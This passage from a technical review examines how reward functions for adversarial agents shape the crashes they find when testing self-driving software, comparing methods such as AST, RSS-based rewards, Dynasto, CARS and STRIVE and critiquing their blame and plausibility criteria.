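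It probably could not reach that figure. Corso and colleagues limited each acceleration to between −1 and 1 and each sensor error to between 0 and 1. With the variances above, one pedestrian at every limit has a distance of about 12 per step, or about 610 over 50 steps. If the published variances are standard deviations, as their symbol σ suggests, the total is about 5,100, which is about half the penalty for not crashing.

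The adversary also benefits from a strenuous attack when it is unlikely to succeed. Raising the chance of a collision by two percentage points reduces the expected penalties by at least 200, which outweighs an extra 150 for effort.

The penalty on actions therefore ranks crashes against each other but hardly ever makes a crash score worse than a run without one. This is by design. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that even a highly unlikely failure should score better than no failure, and in the aircraft version α, the penalty for not crashing, is infinite. Koren and Kochenderfer used constants ten times as large as those of Corso and colleagues. They tested several search methods from 32 sets of starting conditions, and the average action penalty for a collision ranged from 134 to 236, depending on the method. The lowest for any collision was about 92, under a thousandth of the penalty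 for not crashing. Raising α further would not change the order of the crashes.

AST therefore returns a useful crash only if one is possible from the starting position and has a lower penalty than the useless ones. In the first of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, a single pedestrian started close to the road and had to turn towards the car to hit it. The best crash their reinforcement-learning method found had a penalty of 62. In the second, the pedestrian started 2 m further back and collided with the car almost without changing course, for a penalty of only 1.7. The car's software ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, which left it very little time to react. Koren and colleagues blamed the car and suggested that it look beyond the kerb. The third scenario had two pedestrians, and the best crash had a penalty of 52.

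They blamed the pedestrian in the first and third scenarios and wrote that those crashes do not help a designer improve the car. The real fault did receive by far the smallest penalty. But from the other two starting positions, where the search found nothing better, a pedestrian who walked into the car still scored thousands of points more than one who crossed safely.

### Twenty-five failures of the same kind

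Corso and colleagues showed the consequences in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. The lead car started 20 m away at 11.1 m/s, with the second car 17 m behind it at 12.5 m/s. One pedestrian on each side walked towards the road at 0.5 m/s. A failure occurred if the lead car came within 0.5 m of a pedestrian or the car behind, even without contact.

They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches, to look for 25 failures. With the standard reward, all 25 involved the lead car stopping well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moving into the car or too close to it, which no driving policy can do much about once the car has stopped.

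Their first remedy was to reward failures that differ from those already found. In place of the zero for reaching a failure, the adversary receives

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D(\tau,\tau_i),\qquad D(\tau,\tau_i)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert c^k-c_i^k\rVert$$

where τ is the new trajectory, τ_1 to τ_m are the best earlier failures and γ sets the size of the bonus. To compute the dissimilarity D, the program cuts each path into n segments, takes the centre point c of each, and averages the distances between corresponding points. The number of search iterations stayed the same.

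| Type of failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a possible weakness in the cars. The six failures between the two cars look avoidable, at least from the start. Braking at 7 m/s², the second car needs about 11 m to stop and the lead car about 9 m, so an alert driver 17 m behind would have had more than enough room to stop.

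But the dissimilarity reward has no term for blame or plausibility. It produces more useful failures only because the standard search had converged on a useless kind, and it would equally reward a pedestrian who reached a stopped car by a new route. Failures in which the pedestrian reached a stopped car still made up 60% of the total.

### Counting only crashes after improper driving

The second remedy changed which crashes count. In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules for safe distances and proper responses described earlier, to label each step of the car's driving as proper or improper. A collision counted as a failure only if the share of improper steps, f_imp, exceeded a threshold f_crit:

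$$R_{\mathrm{RSS}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision and } f_{\mathrm{imp}}>f_{\mathrm{crit}}\\ -\alpha-\beta f_{\mathrm{imp}} & \text{if the run ends without such a collision}\\ -M(a) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

The adversary now receives a penalty of at least 10,000 when a pedestrian walks into a properly driven car, the same as when there is no crash. The effort penalty could not have been this large at any plausible level of effort.

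The second line probably contains a sign error. Corso and colleagues say they replaced the distance term because runs with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision. On that reasoning, improper driving should reduce the penalty, but in the published formula it increases the penalty. The effect is small, since f_imp cannot exceed 1 and β is a tenth of α.

They trained an adversary with each reward, sampled 1,000 action sequences from each and kept those that ended in a collision. With the standard reward, the car was most often not at fault, and far fewer collisions followed improper driving. With the RSS reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

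The reward and the evaluation use the same measure, which partly guarantees this result. The two runs described in detail are more informative. In the run from the standard adversary, the car slows down and a pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. In the other, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, which never stops because the adversary's sensor errors mislead it. Engineers can address that failure if a real sensor could make such errors. The RSS rules don't test whether one could, and the effort penalty only weakly discourages large errors.

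Corso and colleagues did not combine the two remedies. They set the RSS parameters to a response time of zero and a required braking rate of 0.7 g, and warn that such choices affect which failures the search finds.

### When the penalty is large enough to matter

In a recent application to commercial software, the penalty for unlikely actions was comparable to the penalty for not crashing. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how a planner for self-driving trucks responded when another vehicle cut in. Their adversary could only add errors to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and could not move any road user. At each step, it received the log-probability of the error as a reward. The assumed errors grow with distance, and the longitudinal error has a standard deviation of 2 m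 at 50 m.

They trained the adversary for 300 runs at each of four values of α:

| α | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

Smaller values gave fewer collisions but more probable errors. The trend is uneven, and the search was too short to establish much about the best value. It does show that once the two costs are similar in size, the weight determines whether the adversary attacks at all, which is the same problem the designer faces with a personal reward.

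In their main experiment, Warner and colleagues set α to 5,000 and compared AST with *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS). DiFS repeatedly generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains its generator on those. Ordinary random sampling caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. The trained AST adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS did in 3.1%. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, but the failures it found were much less likely than those from DiFS, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491.

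The AST adversary also pushed the vehicle's perceived position to the right before the collision, although only errors to the left helped to cause one. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the adversary maximising log-probability and reward. That explanation is hard to accept because the most probable error in their model is zero and any needless error lowers the reward, so incomplete training seems more likely.

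A likely failure can still be unavoidable. DiFS found nine collisions in 300 runs. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², its limit according to Warner and colleagues. They classed the other five as failures of the planner.

### Penalties on jerk and on departures from ordinary traffic

Other researchers have put effort penalties on smoothness. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, generate traffic with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a path for each vehicle. During this process they steer one vehicle towards a collision by minimising

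$$L=m(p)\left(\lambda_s L_{\mathrm{space}}+\lambda_t L_{\mathrm{time}}\right)+\lambda_j\left(\overline{\lVert j_e\rVert}+\overline{\lVert j_a\rVert}\right)$$

The first two terms bring the adversary and the tested car to the same place at the same time. The last, called *jerk regularization*, is the average jerk of the two vehicles. Its weight λ_j is 0.3 when the vehicles' paths cross, 0.5 when the adversary approaches from behind and 0.8 when it brakes in front. The multiplier m(p) grows from 0.2 to 3.0 as the scene develops while λ_j stays fixed, so the weight of the jerk term relative to the attack has fallen by a factor of 15 when the vehicles are about to meet.

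Jing and colleagues tested the method without the jerk term on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic:

| Measure | With jerk term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Positions off the road | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Average distance from the recorded paths | 0.747 m | 0.784 m |

All three figures are slightly better with the term, but a difference of half a percentage point over 100 scenes is too small to show a real effect on collisions. None of the figures measures jerk directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much smoother the driving became.

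Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, apply the idea to the generator instead of the vehicle. Their method, E², also steers a diffusion model, by adding a push u_t at each refinement step. They penalise its *quadratic control energy*, with a weight λ, and show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\Vert\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\tfrac12\left\lVert g(t)^{-1}u_t\right\rVert^2dt\right]$$

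The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, here the steered traffic p_u from the model's ordinary traffic p_0. The expression inside the integral is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the push from zero, with g(t), the amount of random noise at that step, as the standard deviation.

The penalty therefore applies to actions that depart from what the model would generate, so a car can brake hard without penalty if the model would have generated hard braking in that situation. This removes a serious drawback of assuming that the expected action is zero, but the quality of the result depends on how well the model represents ordinary traffic. Later sections cover related penalties on distance from a learned human policy.

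In the procedure that E² actually runs, a gain η sets the strength of the attack, and the weight λ does not appear. At low η the adversaries tend to cause side collisions late in the scene, and at high η they cause earlier, frontal ones. The published ablation removes a different part of the method, a term for physical limits and traffic rules. Without that term, collisions rose from 51% to 88% of runs, and runs in which a vehicle left the road rose from 0.10% to 1.44%. The ablation does not separately measure the effect of the energy penalty.

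*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025) describes a simpler way to avoid an expected action of zero. Its optimisation maximises the probability of the adversary's acceleration and jerk under distributions taken from human driving. It also sets fixed limits on speed, acceleration and the change in heading per time step. Like Kuutti and colleagues' limits, these apply regardless of the value assigned to a crash, so they rule out impossible motion.

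### What a measure of effort misses

These penalties can miss implausible behaviour when the actions are gentle. A pedestrian who walks at constant speed into the side of a stopped car has a Mahalanobis distance of zero throughout. The ExamPPO adversary that Guo and colleagues trained, which almost stopped at a junction until the tested car hit it, would have incurred a penalty for braking but not for waiting.

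An effort penalty also doesn't depend on how much room the adversary leaves, because a lane change takes the same steering whether the other car is 6 m or 60 m behind. Humeniuk and colleagues, whose reward requires a safe distance, calculate the gap needed at the moment of the cut-in. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, their formula gives 10 m, so a collision after the cut-in at 6 m would be invalid, while one after the cut-in at 60 m could be a real failure.

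A sum of separate penalties for each step also does not account for patterns over time. A pedestrian who accelerates left and right on alternate steps receives the same total penalty as one who accelerates steadily to the left. A jerk penalty discourages this alternation, but not a slow, senseless swerve.

Penalties can also discourage behaviour that a tester needs. People brake as hard as they can when an animal runs into the road, and children sprint after balls. With the variances of Koren and colleagues, a child who starts running at 2 m/s² has a distance of about 6 at every step, so AST would rank that crash below a collision with an adult who wandered into a stationary car. Kuutti and colleagues also found the fault in their imitation-trained network when the car in front braked at full strength. The search might still return such a crash if α is high and it finds nothing gentler, but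 with a low α the adversary might stop seeking crashes.

In most of these methods the designer chooses the weights by hand. These include the variances, which matter as much as α because they determine which actions count as strenuous. If Koren and colleagues had given lateral acceleration the same variance as longitudinal acceleration, a sideways step towards the car would have had less than a third of the distance it did. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. A model in which the pedestrian, on average, never changes speed or direction is very rough.

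## Traffic rules and blame: paying only for crashes the tested car should have avoided

Effort penalties don't account for right of way or the room left to the tested car, so some designers add rules that do. They give the adversary little or no reward for a crash it caused by breaking a rule. The RSS reward of Corso and colleagues, an early example of a rule-based reward, applied its rules to the tested car's driving, while most other systems apply them to the adversary's.

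### Ranked rules in temporal logic

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, wrote their rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. A speed rule for the adversary looks like this:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(v_{\min}\le v_{adv}\le v_{\lim}\right)$$

G means "always", and the subscript gives the period. For any run, a program can compute the rule's *robustness* ρ, which is positive if the rule held and negative if it was broken. The size of ρ is the margin by which the rule held or was broken. Under a common definition, if an adversary's speed peaks at 28 m/s under a limit of 30, ρ is 2, and if it peaks at 33, ρ is −3. Qin and colleagues restrict ρ to a fixed range, written here as −B to B.

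The designer ranks the adversary's rules by importance. The adversary then receives a single reward at the end of the run:

$$R=\begin{cases}\rho(\neg\psi) & \text{if the adversary kept every rule}\\ -M B & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ψ is the requirement on the tested car, such as keeping a safe distance, so ρ(¬ψ) is positive when the tested car failed. M is the number of rules ranked at or below the most important rule that the adversary broke.

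Suppose the rules, from most to least important, forbid driving backwards, running a red light and speeding. The adversary's penalty is B for speeding alone, 2B for running a red light (whether or not it also speeds) and 3B for driving backwards. The adversary therefore can't gain by running a red light to stay under the speed limit.

The second line doesn't include the tested car's failure. Even a lawful run in which nothing happens scores at least −B, so an illegal crash can never score higher than a lawful run. Chen and colleagues had to choose a weight to get this result, whereas here it follows from the form of the reward. The drawback is that a slight violation is penalised as much as a serious one, so the reward doesn't reflect how close the adversary came to driving lawfully.

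In the cruise-control experiment, the adversary drove ahead of the tested car in a single lane in the CARLA simulator. The only rule it had to follow was a minimum and maximum speed. It caused failures in about 55% of episodes with either of two learning algorithms. However, the tested car had a very weak controller. It aimed to keep 4.7 m between the two front bumpers, and the cars were 4.54 m long, so it tried to follow at a gap of 16 cm.

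In the lane-change experiment, the adversary had to be more than a safe distance ahead of the tested car when it merged into that car's lane. Without this rule, it could always have caused a sideways crash. The collision rate was 71% after 106 training episodes and 76% after 371. Early in training, the adversary changed lanes far from the tested car or drove illegally into it, and later it caused crashes without breaking the rule.

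A third experiment shows more clearly what rules can achieve. The adversary led the tested car towards a yellow light that would turn red after two seconds. The adversary crossed legally on yellow. The tested car followed, braked too late and was in the junction when the light turned red, so it alone had broken the law. After 247 episodes of training, this happened in 64% of episodes.

Qin and colleagues call their adversaries reusable because a learned policy can respond to a changed opponent. In a simple grid pursuit game, an adversary trained against an evader that moved two cells per step also caught one that moved four, from 72.5% of starting positions, compared with 2.9% for random moves.

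### The hazard arbitration reward

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, used much simpler rules. Their adversaries receive 10 points when the tested car collides with anything, and lose 10.5 points for changing lanes or for accelerating or braking harder than a threshold λ, so a crash that needs even one such action brings a net loss of half a point. A small extra reward for closeness speeds up training.

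They tested four drivers. Two were planners that compute the best action for each of a limited set of states, one using value iteration and the other a more cautious variant. The other two, a deep Q-network and a PPO policy, were trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded with one adversary and with three.

| Tested driver | Highway: one / three | Merge: one / three | Roundabout: one / three |
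|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 47.9% / 72.8% | 20.2% / 88.0% | 12.6% / 25.6% |
| Robust value iteration | 47.1% / 85.5% | 32.3% / 90.3% | 13.1% / 27.0% |
| Deep Q-network | 13.6% / 58.2% | 6.8% / 31.0% | 8.6% / 20.8% |
| PPO | 1.9% / 3.7% | 0% / 4.2% | 1.6% / 11.3% |

The two planners often made risky lane changes, so an adversary only had to drive nearby in the next lane to cause a crash. Making the deep Q-network crash took more coordination. In one highway scene, two adversaries drove ahead of it and beside it, and it crashed while trying to overtake between them. In another, they occupied the neighbouring lane and it ran into the vehicle ahead.

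These look like real faults. But Liu and colleagues judged blame by inspecting example scenes, and treated the success rates as rates of crashes the tested car was responsible for. They also criticise Wachi's personal reward for ruling out many such crashes, but their own penalty discourages every lane change, including safe ones, so it too leaves out a large part of ordinary driving.

### Rewards written by a language model

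Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the rewards. For each type of accident, the model describes the scenario, gives criteria for holding the tested car responsible, and then writes several candidate reward functions (six in the published example). The program trains adversaries on each, and human evaluators watch videos of the results and pick the best.

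The chosen reward can still produce the wrong accidents, so Qiu and colleagues train a second reward r̂ from pairs of runs. In each pair, σ¹ shows the intended accident with the tested car at fault, and σ² shows another type of accident or one that was not its fault. The model's probability of preferring the first is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(\sigma^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(\sigma^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(\sigma^2_t)}$$

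Training raises this probability across the dataset, so r̂ learns to score the intended accidents higher. The adversary then trains again with both rewards.

In the published example, the intended accident was a collision while the deep Q-network was changing lanes to the left. The language model's reward checked that the tested car had changed lanes, limited the adversaries' steering and acceleration, and included a test of fault. But 62.3% of the collected runs were accidents that did not count against the tested car, and only 36.7% were of the intended type. After training with the learned filter, the share of the intended type rose to 88.9%.

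Qiu and colleagues compared their method with VDARS, a later version of Liu and colleagues' system. These are the results for the deep Q-network on the highway with three adversaries:

| Accident by the tested car | VDARS | AED without filter | AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a left lane change | 58.2% | 32.2% | 88.9% |
| During a right lane change | 0% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Rear-end collision | 0% | 36.1% | 55.0% |

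The comparison favours AED because AED trains a separate adversary for each type of accident, while VDARS trains one for all of them. Against value iteration with two adversaries, for example, AED caused left-lane-change accidents in 100% of runs and VDARS in 34.2%. But VDARS also caused right-lane-change accidents in 39.6% of runs and rear-end collisions in 2.3%, for a total of 76.1%, the same as Liu and colleagues reported for that setting in 2021.

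The totals agree in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception is the deep Q-network in a roundabout with three adversaries. Qiu and colleagues list zero for every type of accident there, but Liu and colleagues had reported 20.8%, so the zeros may be an error. AED did not exceed 25% for any type of accident in the roundabout, and VDARS did better in some settings.

### Valid and invalid crashes in Dynasto

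Dynasto, a method by Humeniuk and colleagues, labels each crash with three temporal-logic rules based on ISO 34502, an international standard for highway test scenarios. A crash is invalid if the adversary cut in with too small a gap, braked in front of the tested car with too small a gap, or accelerated while behind it in the same lane. Any other collision between the two cars is valid. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

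A valid crash earns the adversary 30 points. An invalid one costs a fifth of the shortfall in metres between the actual and the safe distance, measured when the unsafe manoeuvre began. At every step, the adversary also earns

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{d_{\mathrm{safe}}-d}{d_{\mathrm{safe}}}\right)$$

where d is the current distance between the cars. This term helps the adversary to learn, but it rewards closeness whether or not a crash follows. At 25 m/s, where the safe distance is 10 m, an adversary that stays 6 m away earns 0.4 per step, or 16 points over a full run of 40 steps. An invalid crash then costs at most 2 points directly, although it also ends the run. A valid crash is still the best outcome, but against a tested car that seldom fails, the adversary may earn more by keeping close.

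Once the adversary is trained, Dynasto replays its recorded actions from new starting positions, lanes and speeds chosen by a genetic algorithm. The tested car still reacts, and the program checks each crash again for validity. Within a limit of 4,000 test runs, this found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped about 200 distinct failures per tested driver into about 12 patterns. In the examples they watched, the tested cars changed lanes into a neighbouring vehicle, merged too closely ahead of another car, or failed to brake for a slowing one. All tests used a two-dimensional simulator with only two vehicles.

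### Replaying the crash with a careful driver

A more direct way to decide whether a crash was avoidable is to replay it with a model of a careful and competent driver in the tested car. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in a system called CARS, described in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They keep the adversary's recorded path fixed, and if the model avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the tested car.

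Xiao and colleagues' main driver model comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The modelled driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 6 m/s², depending on the danger. It follows the tested car's original path and cannot steer away, so a crash that only steering could have prevented counts as unavoidable. They also used a Japanese driver model and one based on RSS.

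They generated 408 collisions in scenes from the nuScenes recordings. The UN driver would have avoided 88.7% of them, the Japanese driver 79.7% and the RSS driver 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the other 24%, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which driver is used as the standard.

The UN model would have avoided a smaller share of the crashes from other generators. It would have avoided 7.3% of those from STRIVE, which searches within a learned model of traffic, and 44.8% of those from SafeSim, which steers a diffusion model, though the SafeSim figure is based on only about 29 collisions. Of the crashes produced by the same CARS adversary, 76.4% were avoidable in Chinese highway traffic and 57.5% in a German roundabout, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

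Xiao and colleagues say they train the adversary to cause attributable crashes, but the published reward has no term for blame. It rewards the adversary for approaching and hitting the tested car, and penalizes it for time taken. The careful driver is used only after training.

The high share of avoidable crashes must therefore have another cause, and one comparison suggests it is the traffic model the adversary starts from. This is a diffusion model of recorded traffic that combines eight possible distributions for each action. With only one distribution, the avoidable share fell to 45.2%, and the adversary exceeded a physical limit in 27.4% of time steps instead of 0.04%. The smooth driving inherited from the traffic model probably gave the tested car time to react. CARS is good evidence that blame can be measured after a crash, but not that rewarding blame produces better attacks.

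### Whether adversaries may break traffic rules

The main objection to lawful adversaries is that real drivers do not always obey the law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that in both German and Chinese traffic recordings, roughly one lane change in four left less than a safe distance to the car behind. In the German recordings, drivers lacked a safe distance about 8% of the time. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), which covers more than 14 million data points, a little over half of the drivers kept the safe-distance rule strictly, and the rest bent it to some extent. These figures depend on the assumed reaction time, but a test that excludes close cut-ins omits something that cars meet in ordinary traffic.

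There are also good reasons to restrict adversaries. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by vehicles other than the tested car. Engineers who must sort through such results by hand learn very little from them. Liu and colleagues add that developers who try to fix crashes that were not the car's fault will make it too timid.

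The two positions are compatible if the test allows a violation whenever the tested car could still have avoided the crash. Lu and colleagues accept this principle, writing that a car should cope with rule-breaking drivers but can't be expected to cope with violations that make a collision unavoidable. In practice, their simulated vehicles obey every signal and may slow down ahead of the tested car only if it is at least 30 m behind. With these and similar restrictions, the share of violations caused by the tested car was on average 125% higher than with four earlier methods.

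*KG-ASG* (2026) also makes traffic signals a hard constraint. It requires any collision to involve one designated adversary, which shows which vehicle caused the crash but not whether the tested car should have avoided it.

| System | Restriction on the adversary | Check that the crash was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | No crash reward after breaking any listed rule | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Lane changes and hard acceleration cost more than a crash earns | Inspection of examples |
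| Qiu and colleagues | Limits on steering and acceleration, written by the language model | Criteria for fault and a learned filter |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | No bonus after unsafe cut-ins, unsafe braking or accelerating from behind | Safe-distance formula |
| Lu and colleagues | Signals, speed limits and minimum distances | Minimum distances only |
| Xiao and colleagues | No traffic rules | Replay with a careful driver |

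Only CARS fully separates avoidability from legality. In one of its published crashes, a vehicle drifts across a lane boundary. A court might blame the drifting driver, but if a careful driver in the tested car's place would have braked in time, the crash still reveals a weakness in the tested car. Avoidability seems the better criterion for finding software faults, but it takes more work to apply because it needs a second simulation and a defensible model of a careful driver.

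### Whether an adversary can exploit a blame rule

The clearest experimental failure of a blame rule occurred in AED, where the language model's reward included a test of fault but most of the resulting accidents still did not count. The other loopholes described here are inferred from the published formulas. No experiment measured how often adversaries settled just inside a legal threshold, though training encourages this.

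If a threshold marks the last point at which a good driver could escape, an adversary just inside it provides the hardest fair test. A misplaced threshold can make the test unfair. Dynasto calculates its safe distance by assuming that the tested car reacts in 0.2 seconds. If both cars travel at 25 m/s and can brake equally hard, a cut-in at 12 m followed by full braking would count as valid. A driver with the UN model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds would travel almost 19 m before braking and hit the adversary. Whether that crash is the tested car's fault depends on whether we expect a machine to react faster than a person.

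Qin and colleagues' lane-change rule may be even looser. If its safe distance is the 4.7 m used in the cruise-control experiment, the adversary can merge with 16 cm between the bumpers without breaking the rule.

Other loopholes come from what a rule omits. Under the hazard arbitration reward, an adversary can approach the tested car from behind with an acceleration just below λ, hit it and keep all 10 points, because the reward does not depend on which car ran into the other. In Dynasto, a rear-end collision by the adversary is invalid only if the adversary accelerated, so an adversary that holds its speed and hits the tested car as it slows down breaks none of the three rules and earns the full bonus. Humeniuk and colleagues did not report this behaviour among the patterns they inspected.

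A distance rule can also hide the tested car's faults. If the tested car follows the adversary much too closely and the adversary brakes, Dynasto labels the crash invalid because the gap was too small, even though the tested car may have closed the gap itself. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the adversary is not allowed to brake. Under RSS, the tested car would be at fault. The fixed 30 m is also far too strict for town traffic, where a car travelling at 10 m/s and following 15 m behind another has 1.5 seconds to react if both brake equally hard.

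The adversary's path stays fixed during replay, so when the careful driver brakes, the adversary may pass harmlessly in front. An adversary that reacts could have slowed down too and still caused the crash. The share of avoidable crashes in CARS therefore applies only to those exact paths, and could be lower against a reactive adversary. But the CARS adversary had no incentive to exploit this weakness, because the replay result was never part of its reward.

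## STRIVE and SAGE: searching within a learned model of traffic

The CARS adversary got its smooth driving from a model of recorded traffic. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used such a model to search for crashes. Its system, STRIVE, adjusts a short list of numbers from which a neural network generates the driving, rather than adjusting an adversary's steering or acceleration directly. Since the network has learned from real traffic, most lists should produce believable driving.

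### STRIVE's traffic model

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder trained on the cars and trucks in the nuScenes recordings. Given a map and two seconds of past motion, it generates the next six seconds of motion for every vehicle in the scene.

During training, an encoder compresses each vehicle's recorded future into 32 numbers, its *latent variables* z, and a decoder turns them back into a trajectory. A third network, the prior, learns to predict from the past and the map alone which values of z are likely. Training minimises

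$$L_{\mathrm{recon}}+w_{\mathrm{KL}}L_{\mathrm{KL}}+w_{\mathrm{coll}}L_{\mathrm{coll}}$$

The first term measures the difference between the decoded and recorded trajectories, the second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior's prediction, and the third penalises collisions and driving off the road. After training, the decoder can generate new traffic from chosen values of z.

The decoder outputs accelerations, which pass through a bicycle model, so even a very unlikely z gives motion that a vehicle could physically make. With the bicycle model, however, the vehicle overlapped non-drivable ground in 10.6% of sampled trajectories, compared with 7.2% when the network predicted positions directly.

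### The search for a crash

STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and finds the latent variables that reproduce it. It then changes those of every vehicle except the tested car, over 200 steps, to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}+L_{\mathrm{prior}}+L_{\mathrm{init}}+L_{\mathrm{coll}}$$

The first two terms are

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\sum_{i,t}\delta_t^i\,\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{prior}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\gamma^i\log p(z^i\mid X,M)$$

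where y is the position of vehicle i at time t, ŷ is the position of the tested car, X is the past motion of the N vehicles and M is the map. L_adv pulls vehicles towards the tested car, and L_prior keeps their latent variables likely. L_init holds them near the values that reproduce the recording. L_coll discourages the other vehicles from hitting each other or leaving the road.

The tested car's software is a black box, so STRIVE also represents the car inside the traffic model. At each step, it runs the real software and adjusts the car's latent variables so that the modelled car's motion matches the result. The search can then calculate how a small change in another vehicle's driving would alter the gap between that vehicle and the tested car.

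The weights δ add up to 1 over all vehicles and time steps and are largest where a vehicle is closest to the tested car, so the adversary is selected during the search. The weight γ is 1 minus a vehicle's total δ. In an example with one time step and three vehicles 2, 5 and 10 m from the tested car, the nearest has a δ of about 0.95 and a γ of about 0.05, while the other two have a γ near 1. The most likely adversary is therefore almost exempt from the prior term, which requires vehicles to drive in a likely way. Rempe and colleagues chose this deliberately because the recordings contain no collisions, and they found it difficult to make a vehicle hit the tested car at all with a strong prior term.

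They also set δ to zero for any vehicle behind the tested car, to discourage malicious rear-end crashes. The search still produced rear-end crashes in which a car in front braked suddenly, the tested car braked too, and a third vehicle hit the tested car from behind. They added an extra penalty to discourage such crashes.

### The search for a way out

A second search checks whether the tested car could have survived. It keeps the other vehicles' paths fixed and changes the tested car's latent variables until its trajectory avoids every collision, stays on the road and remains likely under the prior. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene.

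Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 eight-second scenes and removed those in which no vehicle could plausibly reach the tested car or the tested car hardly moved, which left fewer than 500. A rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of these scenes as recorded and in 27.4% after the search. The second search found a solution for 86.8% of the crashes, so about one in ten of the original scenes produced a crash with a solution. When the tested car replayed its recorded path instead, it crashed in 43.7% of scenes, and 82.4% of those crashes had a solution.

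For comparison, they built a baseline that optimised one vehicle's accelerations through a bicycle model, with a penalty on large accelerations but no learned traffic model. Both methods caused a crash in 139 of the same scenes, with the tested car replaying its path:

| Measure | Baseline | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary overlapped non-drivable ground | 16.5% | 10.8% |
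| Distance to the nearest recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Crashes with a solution | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The learned model clearly helped, but the likelihood term seems to have done little to make the adversary's driving plausible. Removing the term, L_prior, hardly changed the adversary's average acceleration or its likelihood under the prior, although the adversary left the road more often (in 19.1% of crashes instead of 13.3%). A small effect is expected, because the term nearly exempts the adversary. The decoder and the recorded starting point probably account for most of the plausibility of its driving.

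Another variant removed L_init and held the adversary to the same likelihood prior as the other agents. It caused crashes in 30.5% of scenes, compared with 34.6% when only L_init was removed, so the full-strength prior reduced crashes less than its designers feared. But only 76.1% of the crashes had a solution, compared with 86.8% under the full objective, which suggests that more ordinary attacks can be harder to avoid.

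### The failures its designers show

In one published failure, the adversary drives across non-drivable ground to reach the tested car. Rempe and colleagues call this technically possible but extreme, and say it usually happens when no better-placed vehicle is nearby. Such failures are easy to detect and discard. Some of this off-road driving may not come from the attack, because ordinary samples from the traffic model leave the road about as often as STRIVE's adversaries do.

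The opposite failure is harder to fix. The search has difficulty producing familiar dangers that were rare in the training data, such as a parked car pulling out into traffic.

The third failure is in the solution search, which works on the whole scene at once and so can use parts of the adversary's path that the tested car could not yet have observed. In the published example, the tested car avoids the crash by staying out of the roundabout before there is any sign of a threat. A real driver could not know to do this, so some crashes that STRIVE counts as solvable are unavoidable in practice.

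This may partly explain why the second search solved more than 80% of STRIVE's crashes, while the UN driver in Xiao and colleagues' replays avoided only 7.3%. That driver can only brake, so the replays are a much stricter test. The share of crashes that a good driver could avoid probably lies between the two.

The filter also discards some scenes in which the crash was avoidable. Rempe and colleagues tried many different settings of the rule-based planner on the generated crashes. On average, 29.8% of settings avoided the crash in scenes with a known solution, compared with 11.8% in scenes without one. The discarded scenes were therefore harder overall.

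### SAGE: ranking trajectories in pairs

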